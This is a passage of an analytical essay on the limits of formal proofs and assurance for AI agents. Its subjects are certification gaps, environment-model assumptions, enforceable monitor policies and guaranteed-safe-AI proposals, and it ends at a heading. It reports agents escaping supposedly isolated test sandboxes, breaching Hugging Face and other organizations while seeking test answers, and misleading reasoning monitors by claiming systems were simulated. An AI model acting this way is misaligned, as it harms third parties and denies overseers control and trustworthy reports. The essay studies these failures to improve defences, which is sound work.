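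The Orange Book tied what a product must do to how rigorously it was evaluated, and the later Common Criteria separate the two. The vendor states its claims in a *security target*, which is the basis for the evaluation, and a level from EAL1 to EAL7 describes the rigour of the examination. A product can therefore earn a high level for a modest claim. Murray and colleagues noted that even EAL7, which requires a formal model of the policy and a formal specification, doesn't require a proof about the code. They gave the example of INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system for aircraft and other critical uses. Its information-flow proof is about a detailed, handwritten model, which is connected to the code by a careful informal argument. If a programmer changes the code without updating the model, the proof still checks, even though the model may no longer match the code.

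A certificate also applies only to an *evaluated configuration*, meaning the exact version, settings and hardware that the evaluators examined. In 1995 Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received an Orange Book rating of C2, but only for machines without a network connection. Most customers had bought it to use on a network, so the rating, though accurate, was little evidence of how secure their own computers were. Software updates raise the same difficulty, because installing one promptly may take a system out of its evaluated configuration, while delaying it may leave a known flaw in place.

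Repeated evaluation does not remove the risk either. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon security chips. The chips were in YubiKey 5 devices, which people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in. By NinjaLab's count, about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels over 14 years had missed the flaw that EUCLEAK exploits.

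It was a timing channel in the code for digital signatures. To sign a message, the chip picks a secret random number k and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + r × d) mod n,

where h comes from the message, r comes from k, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Everything except k and d is public. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore rearrange the equation to get the key:

d = (s × k − h) × r⁻¹ mod n.

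The time Infineon's code took to compute k⁻¹ depended on the number it was inverting. Roche opened a device, held a probe near the chip, and recovered the key from the electromagnetic signals the chip gave off during a few minutes of access. An attacker could use the key to copy the device. The maker, Yubico, replaced the code in new devices, but customers can't update the software in old ones.

EUCLEAK doesn't refute any theorem. The attack requires some skill and physical possession of the key, so most owners were in little danger, and the devices still protected them well against fake login pages. But evaluators at these levels are supposed to look for this kind of leak, using laboratory equipment and expert attackers. About 80 evaluations missed it, so a buyer shouldn't read another certificate as a finding that the chip has no such flaw. The evaluations weren't independent, though, since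 they covered related products that shared the same code, and later evaluators may well have relied on earlier conclusions.

### Cheaper proofs written by AI

Few products have a proof that covers their code, mainly because of cost. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that this may change. They based their agenda on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. The participants ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, but it didn't make their list of the ten most cost-effective priorities.

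Gekker and colleagues argue that AI agents will soon be too fast and too numerous for people to watch, so the infrastructure around them needs guarantees that hold whatever an agent tries. Few engineers can use verification tools, and the work has always been laborious, but AI coding agents could do much of it. They suggest building a network that provably limits how much data an agent can send out, audit logs that are provably complete, and tools to prove that an AI's rewrite of a program behaves like the original. They say that verification can't eliminate all risks. They also disclose that one contributor co-founded a company whose products closely match this recommendation, and that independent reviewers examined the paper with that in mind.

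The technical case is reasonable because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. If Isabelle accepts 200,000 lines of proof written by a language model, no person needs to read them. Many parts of the software around an agent are also small. Heiser reports that most components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines each, and that early experiments suggest it is feasible to verify such components automatically.

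People, or other AI models, would still have to decide what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5, a language model, to rediscover 21 known bugs in widely used software. One method was to write an informal proof that the code was correct. This exposed all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule that each program was meant to obey, but only eight when the model had to work out the rule from the code. The proofs were informal and the sample was small, but working out what to prove appears to have been a large part of the difficulty.

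Even if proofs became easy to produce, they would still rest on assumptions about the hardware and start-up code. A company with a complete, machine-written proof of the office assistant's checker would still be assuming that the chip follows its manual, that the start-up code loads the right software, and that nobody can learn secrets by timing its operations. The start-up assumption can fail. In the same series of tests, Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component that chips use to make sure they load only approved software. The flaw was in Caliptra's update process and could have let the chip run unapproved software.

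Wider use of proofs would also bring more verified components together. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warns in a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that every component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs at the interfaces between components, so if proofs come to require much less effort, it would make sense to put the effort saved into examining those interfaces.

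## Assumptions about the deployment environment

Premise 4 is that the environment matches the assumptions of the proof. Even if the office assistant's checker runs exactly as its engineers proved, the proof still depends on conditions outside the checker, such as internal addresses not forwarding mail to outsiders and the assistant having no other way to send anything. Krentsel and colleagues argue that for most real systems, nobody can certify this premise once and for all.

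### Three gaps

In Krentsel and colleagues' account, developers and coding agents revise a program P until an evaluator E, such as a set of tests, a code review or a proof checker, accepts it. E compares P with written requirements R under an *environment model* M, which describes the conditions in which P is supposed to run. R only partly records the intent I of the people who rely on P, and they will use P in the real world W. The evaluator therefore supports the claim that P satisfies R under M, whereas assurance concerns the claim that P satisfies I in W.

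| Gap | Definition | Can a proof close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | E accepts P, but P violates R in some situation that M allows | Yes, for fixed R and M |
| Requirement gap | R differs from I | Not in general |
| Model gap | M differs from W | Not in general |

Testing usually leaves an evaluation gap because it covers only some of the situations in M, whereas a sound proof covers all of them. Moon and Varshney list three ways an agent behind their verified containment layer could still cause a safety failure. The refinement proof might fail, which is an evaluation gap that Dafny would detect. An outside effect might bypass the verified interface, which would violate effect exclusivity and is a model gap. Or the policy might not express what people wanted, which is a requirement gap.

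Narrowing one gap doesn't necessarily narrow another. For example, unpredictable test values would have narrowed the key-value store's model gap but not its requirement gap.

A program that an evaluator correctly accepted can also fail later because its environment changes. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs well on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. The program has not changed, and the proof or test result still holds for the original environment, but it does not cover the updated one.

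### Why a proof cannot close the model gap

To certify that the model gap is closed, someone would have to show that M omits nothing that affects whether P does what people want. Reasoning within M can't show this, because the question is about what lies outside M. Proving that P works in a fuller formal description of the world wouldn't settle the question either, because that description is another environment model, which could also omit something relevant.

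Suppose the checker's engineers treat every address at the company's domain as inside. They then learn that some employees forward their mail, so they add the forwarding rules to M and prove that the checker blocks any address that forwards outside. The new proof assumes that the list of forwarding rules is complete. If they also add the mail server that keeps the list, the proof assumes that nobody creates a rule between the check and the delivery. Each version covers more than the last, but none proves that what it omits is harmless.

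The engineers could instead test the assistant in the real world, but some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, such as a large outage or a break-in, and others don't exist yet. Using a program may also change its environment. For example, once employees trust the assistant, they may stop checking who is on the recipient list.

The argument convincingly rules out a proof that M is complete, but it doesn't make any particular assumption doubtful. Engineers can often collect strong evidence for an assumption through ordinary inspection and testing. A regulator who uses "certify" to mean "approve on good grounds" can still certify a system, as long as the grounds include evidence about the world.

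For rules about forbidden actions, the environment model M only has to allow everything the world might do. It can be inaccurate, allowing much that never happens as well. Security researchers use this when they model a language model that can output anything, or an attacker who can write every incoming email. A proof that allows for such an attacker needs no assumption about which senders are honest. The method works only for things that M can represent. If M includes emails but not calendar invitations, it can allow every possible email and still miss a leak caused by an invitation.

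### The 8-bit adder

Krentsel and colleagues accept that both outer gaps can close if somebody sets explicit bounds on the intent and the world. Their example is a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 255 and outputs

(x + y) mod 256,

so that 200 and 100 give 44. The intent is limited to this one property. M contains all 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of inputs and the Boolean rules that the circuit's gates follow. Krentsel and colleagues say that one can then certify both gaps as closed, but only for this property. Timing, power consumption, temperature tolerance and faults would each require additions to R and M.

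The adder is a real exception if it is a circuit diagram, because the Boolean rules define it completely and M and W are therefore the same. For an adder made of silicon, someone has to establish that the physical gates follow those rules. In a simple design, adding 1 to 255 sends a carry through all eight positions in turn. Even if every gate works properly, a computer that reads the output before the carry arrives gets the wrong number.

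An engineer could test all 65,536 pairs on the chip in a fraction of a second. A perfect result would show that this chip added correctly at that speed, voltage and temperature. It would be good evidence, but not proof, that the chip will add correctly tomorrow. In an appendix, Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods for hardware narrow the model gap only to the extent that the digital description represents the manufactured chip. The exception therefore covers the diagram but not the chip. It also covers pure mathematics, because a proof checked in Lean is about a formal system and needs no facts about the world outside it.

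The physical adder is still a much easier case than the office assistant. It depends on few conditions, which chip makers have measured for decades. The assistant reads email from anybody, its users change jobs, and some senders may be looking for an assumption that fails.

### Isolation that was not there

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that they had wrongly assumed that agents in test environments could affect the outside world only by approved routes. Neither company had published a proof about those environments, so the incidents don't refute a theorem, but a containment proof would have needed the same assumption.

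On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its AI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. It described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents could reach the internet and one another, although OpenAI had assumed they could do neither.

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused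 by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. (Krentsel and colleagues count three runs, apparently one for each incident.) Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had both wrongly assumed that the machines had no internet access.

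In the incident Anthropic considered to have the most serious impact, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. Two of the organizations did not know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. The first review had missed the set of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

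The harmful runs were hard to find by sampling because they were rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a person who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Testing the assumption directly would have been much easier. Anthropic says that carefully validating every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

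The same check might not have protected OpenAI, which had tested and validated its sandbox. Anthropic's assumption was false before any agent acted, whereas OpenAI's held until the sandbox faced agents that were apparently better at finding weaknesses than its testers.

It is now less clear how much the environment was to blame. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, the tendency of an AI model to behave as its developers intend. Krentsel and colleagues quoted that assessment and also classified the incidents partly as hallucination, because Claude seemed to be working from a false model of its environment in which real systems were simulated.

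In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation after its researchers reran parts of the most worrying incident with edited evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they acted recklessly. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. OpenAI likewise attributes its incident to both misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards.

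Both companies had switched off safeguards that they use in released products so they could measure what the AI models could do. Safety then depended largely on isolation and on how the AI models behaved. The problem extends beyond these two companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes.

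### Whether stronger AI models weaken an assumption

Moon and Varshney claim that progress in AI does not affect containment proofs, because these depend on whether the running software matches its specification, which they call "a property of deterministic code that does not weaken with model capability". Safety methods that act on the model itself, such as training it to behave well, depend on assumptions that become harder to verify as the model grows more capable.

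Krentsel and colleagues stress that agents search for whatever R and M omit. An agent can try many solutions in parallel and learn more about what the evaluator rewards from each error message or test score. It can do this without wanting to deceive anyone. The OpenAI incident fits this description. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's AI models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. The agents seem to have looked hardest for a way around the rules when they couldn't find a solution within them.

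Both claims can be true. The software determines whether a route around the checker exists, so installing a new language model doesn't create one, but agents differ greatly in whether they find and use an existing route.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the office assistant has an unknown route around its checker. If such a route exists, the old language model has a 1% chance of finding it within a year and the new one has a 90% chance. (All three numbers are invented.) The yearly risk of a bypass is then

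- 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% with the old language model,
- 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% with the new one.

The assumption is exactly as likely to be true as before, but relying on it has become 90 times as dangerous.

After a year without a bypass under the old language model, the chance that a route exists has fallen only from 5% to 4.95%, because the old model would almost certainly have failed to find it. A year without one under the new model would lower the chance to about 0.5%. Years of safe operation before an upgrade may therefore provide very little evidence about safety afterwards.

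Moon and Varshney go further and conclude that the remaining problem grows with engineering effort on the containment layer rather than with the AI model's capability. This is too optimistic because effect exclusivity also depends on the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware, as they acknowledge, and the effort needed to secure those depends on who is attacking them. Effect exclusivity may also depend on employees, who don't behave deterministically like the code does. An agent that can't email the merger plan to an outsider might persuade an employee to do it.

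More capable agents can also help defenders. Krentsel and colleagues expect them to find and repair the common gaps, leaving gaps that involve rare conditions or facts specific to one organization. For example, an agent might learn to delete files properly but not consider whether they should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. They think each remaining gap may take more effort to find than the last.

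An agent's willingness to exploit a gap matters as well as its ability. In a simulated version of its most serious incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Even if the figures are right, they are test results for particular AI models and do not amount to a guarantee.

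### Stating, testing and monitoring assumptions

The first step is to write each assumption in a form that somebody can check. An engineer can test the claim "No machine in the test can open a connection to an address that is not on this list", while "The test environment is isolated" is too vague. Krentsel and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption, the person responsible for it, and the events that would invalidate it.

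Engineers should then try to make the assumption fail. The person or program that does this should be at least as capable as the agent that will run there, or the result will be as uninformative as the old language model's clean record. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company is investing in automated tests in which its own AI models continuously attack its boundaries. Adding reviewers helps less if they all work from the same description of the environment, because they may all overlook the same omission.

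Some assumptions will fail after testing, so the running system needs monitors. Krentsel and colleagues propose a separate monitor for each important assumption that software can observe. For example, a network monitor can report a forbidden connection before harm follows. OpenAI already had monitors that read its AI models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

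Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can be misled by what the agent says. Anthropic tried some new monitors of this kind on its incidents, and they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the monitor also accepted the AI model's statements that everything was simulated. Another set of monitors, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. If the assumption is that no connection goes outside the building, monitoring the connections is safer than relying on the agent's account of them.

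Someone also has to act on the alarm. One OpenAI team saw instances of forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the breach, but the people who later handled the resulting security problems didn't understand the significance of the agents' actions. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts, unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

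Damage is easier to limit if the agent has few permissions and the most valuable data and credentials are stored elsewhere. OpenAI has redesigned its network controls so that breaking one should not be enough to reach the internet. If two barriers each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 cases. But two barriers built from the same software may well share a flaw. Krentsel and colleagues would also restrict agents to reversible actions when nobody is available to settle an open question. For the office assistant, that could mean saving a draft instead of sending it.

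The table applies these steps to three assumptions behind the office assistant's proof.

| Assumption | Test before use | Monitor in use | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside addresses deliver only to insiders | Send marked messages and trace where they arrive | Report every new forwarding rule | The company changes its mail provider |
| Every message passes the checker | Try to send by every other route | Compare the mail server's log with the checker's | The assistant gains a feature, such as calendar invitations |
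| Labels match the contents | Have employees label a sample independently | Have employees inspect some outgoing messages each week | A new department starts using the assistant |

The last column is easy to neglect, because a repair can make a system look safe again without anyone revisiting the assumption that failed. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation. Its staff closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had internet access again. The repairs fixed the faults staff had found, but the tests still relied on the assumption that the environment was isolated.

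After the breach, OpenAI paused the riskiest work and reviewed each type of workload separately before allowing it to resume. This is closer to what Krentsel and colleagues recommend, which is to find out whether the program, requirements, environment model or evaluator was at fault, correct it, repeat the evaluation, and gradually resume use.

A safety case needs the same treatment, because the setting it was written for may change. If the company replaces the office assistant's language model, for example, the proof about the checker would need no revision, but the company should repeat its search for other ways to send a message. It should have the new model do the searching, in a copy of the system with no real secrets and no outside connection.

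## Harms that a security property does not express

Premise 5 is that the property covers the harms that matter. People worry that an AI model will deceive them, give them bad medical advice or help somebody build a weapon, but such harms do not appear in any of the theorems about Fides, LLMbda, PocketFlow and PerMIT.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider of Cornell University asked which policies a program can enforce by watching another program run and stopping it just before it breaks a rule. The office assistant's checker is a monitor of this kind. It has a record of what the assistant has done so far, but not of what the assistant will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that any policy enforceable in this way must meet three conditions:

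1. The policy judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are what verification researchers call safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The first condition rules out noninterference. A monitor also can't enforce the rule that every customer eventually gets a reply, because at any moment the reply might still come. A one-day deadline would make the rule a safety property, since a violation would then be definite, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it. It could only stop the assistant, which wouldn't produce a reply.

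These limits apply to monitors, not to proofs in general. Engineers can compare a system's possible runs by analysing its design before it runs, as in the LLMbda proof.

| Harm | What a checker needs to know | Can a monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays an unapproved account | The account and the approved list | Yes |
| The assistant opens a file before the user logs in | The order of past actions | Yes |
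| A room booking reveals the merger | What the assistant would have booked without a merger | Not exactly, but a proof about the design can exclude it |
| A customer never gets a reply | Everything the assistant will ever do | No |
| An email contains a dangerous falsehood | The facts, and the reader's situation | Only if it has those facts |

Dantas and colleagues found that monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on AI agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. A harmful plan can consist of steps that each look reasonable. For example, an agent limited to £1,000 per payment can still make ten payments of £900. A rule about the daily total would stop this, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

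### An authorized email with a false sentence

An unauthorized payment is easy to define because the agent submits it as a *typed action*, a request with named fields such as an account and an amount. The checker compares the account with a list and the amount with a limit. Deception and bad advice, however, occur in the text of a message, and no field records whether that text is true.

Suppose Alice asks the office assistant to tell Dan, a visitor with a nut allergy, whether the satay at lunch contains nuts. The assistant wrongly writes that it doesn't.

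This email breaks none of the rules in the earlier examples. Alice requested it, Dan is a permitted recipient, and nothing in it is confidential. The assistant would have written the same words whatever the merger plan contained, so noninterference holds. The containment theorem also holds, because the email went through the verified interface and the interface's policy allowed it. Alice might have approved the exact text if she didn't know the recipe.

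The checker fails because it lacks the necessary information. Schneider's conditions don't explain the failure, since sending a false statement is a definite bad step that no later step can undo. Suppose the kitchen leaves peanuts out of the satay on Monday and puts them in on Tuesday. The same email is then true on Monday but false and dangerous on Tuesday. A checker that receives only the email must give the same answer on both days, so it will either block a true message or let a false one through.

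The company could give the checker the kitchen's recipe database. Engineers could also bar the language model from writing about allergens and have the software copy a "contains nuts" field from the database into the email. They could then prove that the field always matches the database. This would turn part of the content into a typed action and probably make Dan safer. The proof would still assume that the kitchen keeps its database up to date, which is a model gap. The assistant might also write "you'll be fine with the satay" elsewhere in the email. To prevent that, the company would have to recognize every sentence that implies something about nuts, or forbid free text. A fixed form is reasonable for allergen notices, but people also want an office assistant to write letters, which require free text.

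Some typed actions are just as hard to judge. If Alice approves a convincing invoice from a fraudster, the payment request looks like an honest one. Some harmful content, such as an email that contains a particular password, is easy to catch. Catching a harm depends on whether the checker has the facts that make something harmful, in a form that a program can test.

A security property does not express the harm that most advice can do, because that harm depends on the circumstances. Telling someone to stop taking a drug might save one patient and kill another. A genuine photograph can mislead people if it has the wrong date under it. If someone wrote a program that reliably recognized harmful advice, developers could use it directly as a filter, which would solve most of the problem before anyone started on a proof.

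### What undecidability rules out

Some people argue that safety proofs are mathematically impossible, however well anyone defines harm. The classical result in computer security comes from Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who in 1976 studied systems with a permission matrix much like Bell and LaPadula's M. Each system has a finite list of commands, which check whether certain permissions are in the matrix and then add or remove permissions or create or delete subjects and objects. They called a system safe for a given permission, such as "read", if no sequence of commands could ever add that permission to a cell that did not already contain it.

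"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a system as a matrix of permissions and a set of commands that change it. The system is safe for a given permission if the commands can never enter that permission in a cell that lacked it. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. The proof makes the matrix imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, the symbol on it becomes a permission, and each instruction becomes one or more commands. Creating a new subject lengthens the tape. The commands enter the "read" permission only if the machine halts. An algorithm that decided safety would also decide whether any Turing machine halts, which Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

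The result depends on how much the commands can do. If they can't create subjects or objects, the matrix has finitely many possible states, and an algorithm can in principle check them all. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found an algorithm for systems where each command makes only one change.

Even in the general case, many individual systems are easy to prove safe. For example, a system is safe for "read" if none of its commands ever adds "read" to a cell. The theorem implies only that any checker that never approves an unsafe system will fail to approve some safe ones. A certifier can accept this limit and refuse every design that lacks a proof, and developers can simplify their designs until they can prove them safe. Some safe designs will never get a certificate, which is a real drawback, but the certificates that are issued are still correct.

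*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, argues from computability theory that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never performs an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, objects to popular summaries that took the paper to show that complex AI systems must have unintended consequences. It points out that if those summaries were right, there would be huge implications for the well-established field of formal verification. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if somebody could build a safe system, nobody could prove it safe. If "safe" means meeting a precise property, seL4 is a counterexample. If it means harmless in the real world, the claim is much more plausible, mainly because the world differs from any formal model of it rather than because of undecidability.

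### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026) offers a newer argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a million random bits almost always has a complexity of about a million bits.

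Here x encodes one interaction with an AI system (its input, its output and the policy), and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan considers any fixed formal theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. The theorem states that for all sufficiently large n, T can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose T did prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all the proofs in T, find the first one of this form and print its x. The program would need to contain the number n, which takes about 20 bits, and a description of T. If that description takes a few thousand bits, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits. But it prints x, which contradicts the statement that x needs a program longer than a million bits.

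This doesn't establish Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above some level of complexity. A verifier only has to prove P(x). The theorem shows that T can't prove P(x) and K(x) > n together, and the half it can't prove may be K(x) > n. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a fixed theory can't prove such statements for large n.

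If the policy allows everything, every x is compliant, and T can prove this in one line. Hasan's assumptions and theorem still hold, but T certifies every interaction, however complex. More realistically, the office assistant's checker can confirm that an email's recipient is inside the organization even if the body is a million random characters. Whenever a program can check compliance by a finite calculation, a theory with basic arithmetic can prove P(x) for each compliant x, because the calculation can be written out as a proof.

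Hasan's remedy of attaching a proof to each interaction is sensible. But the paper defines verification as the existence of a proof in the theory T. If the paper's conclusion were correct, some compliant interactions would have no such proof to attach, and developers would have to keep changing T.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for covering these harms is to put the missing facts into the formal model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

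- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Engineers can prove relations between inputs and outputs without a world model, but they need one to try to prove relations between inputs and outcomes. In Dan's case, the specification might require that the chance of any reader falling ill because of an email stays below one in ten million. The world model would include the recipe, Dan's allergy and what he is likely to do after reading the reply.

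Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough assurance for the most dangerous systems, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding harmful inputs. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also compare AI to bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but engineers' knowledge of steel and loads also came from extensive testing.

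Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Handwritten rules for limited properties, such as those for the office assistant, are at level 3. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every situation. The scale for verifiers goes from 0 to 10, with ordinary ad hoc testing at level 1. They say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above.

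Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), because even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. In their plan, programs carry proofs of their own compliance, and secure hardware refuses to run any program without one. They imagine requiring similar proofs from drones and DNA synthesis machines, so that a terrorist who planned to release a virus would face a barrier at every stage. They expect that the programs carrying these proofs will generally not be neural networks. Neural networks would help discover useful algorithms, which other AI tools would turn into code that people can verify.

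"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" says that anyone who wants an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must run only versions that provably obey those requirements. If a "guarantee" means a mathematical proof, it is nearly true by definition that only proof can provide one. But something that is provably impossible in a world model may still be possible in the world, and nobody has yet written a formal definition of "never lies" that covers ordinary conversation.

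### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm may depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the AI model never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful avoids some of these problems, but then engineers need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. The requirement also wouldn't protect a user if the model mistakenly believed that a dangerous recipe was safe.

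Developers could use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies harm. The danger is that a measure stops being a good one when people or programs optimize for it, an observation known as Goodhart's law. For example, a medical chatbot trained to minimize complaints may learn to reassure patients who ought to see a doctor.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification can be cautious, forbidding some harmless behaviour to exclude all the harmful behaviour. Engineers can also specify the whole system instead of each part. For example, nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to define. AI models could propose specifications and look for cases in which two candidates conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that almost every other approach to AI safety has to formalize what developers want at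 some point.

These replies work well for cars and power stations, where people broadly agree on what counts as an accident, but less well for conversation. A cautious rule for medical advice may forbid most useful advice, and finding a case where two definitions conflict doesn't establish which is right.

Tegmark and Omohundro thought in 2023 that the two really hard steps were generating code that meets a specification and proving that it does. They wanted people to write the specification with help from AI. Dantas and colleagues concluded in 2026 that specification is the bottleneck for AI agents.

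### Modelling people and biology

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that screens DNA orders and rejects any sequence whose risk of harmful use exceeds a cautious limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease. Critics answer that biology is far from being able to provide such a model. One of the most detailed cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simplified cell with about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion far more complicated cells, and an infection can last for weeks. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

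A narrower rule avoids most of this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. The machine would compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, which checks a typed action without simulating the body. It would stop somebody from ordering a listed virus, but not a new one that an AI model had designed.

People are at least as hard to predict as cells. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This works well when safety depends little on the person's choice, as with a lift, which can be safe whichever buttons people press. In Dan's case, if the set includes ignoring a clear warning and eating the satay anyway, even a correct email fails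 the specification. If the modeller removes that possibility, the proof covers only visitors who heed warnings.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system powerful enough to endanger humanity would need to make complicated plans that work reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing than it sounds, because an attacker needs only one successful plan and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every plan that the specification should exclude.

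Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include an estimate of its own error. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and engineers have proved that a plan of n steps is safe according to the model. They should then believe that the plan will be safe in reality with probability at least

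(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the bound for a plan of 1,000 steps is 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound falls to about 37%. The proof is the same in both cases, so researchers need experiments to estimate ε.

### Obtaining accurate initial data

Even perfect knowledge of the laws of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which researchers must infer from observations while allowing for uncertainty.

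Critics think this deserves more than a footnote, because collecting such data can be the most expensive part of building a model. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map contains roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. The researchers still had to correct errors in the small map by hand.

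For many purposes, a world model probably doesn't need to be complete. Doctors establish safe doses without recording every cell in a patient, and a world model could use their results. But those results come from trials on samples of people, so a guarantee that relies on them would be no better than the trials, even if the verifier combined them correctly with other evidence. If the modeller allows for everything the trials leave uncertain, the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

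Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the running system for signs that its world model is wrong, and hand control to a simpler backup when necessary. A self-driving car can't simply switch itself off on a motorway, so the backup has to bring it safely to a stop. This is sensible engineering, but it helps only if the signs appear before the harm occurs.

### The programme in 2026

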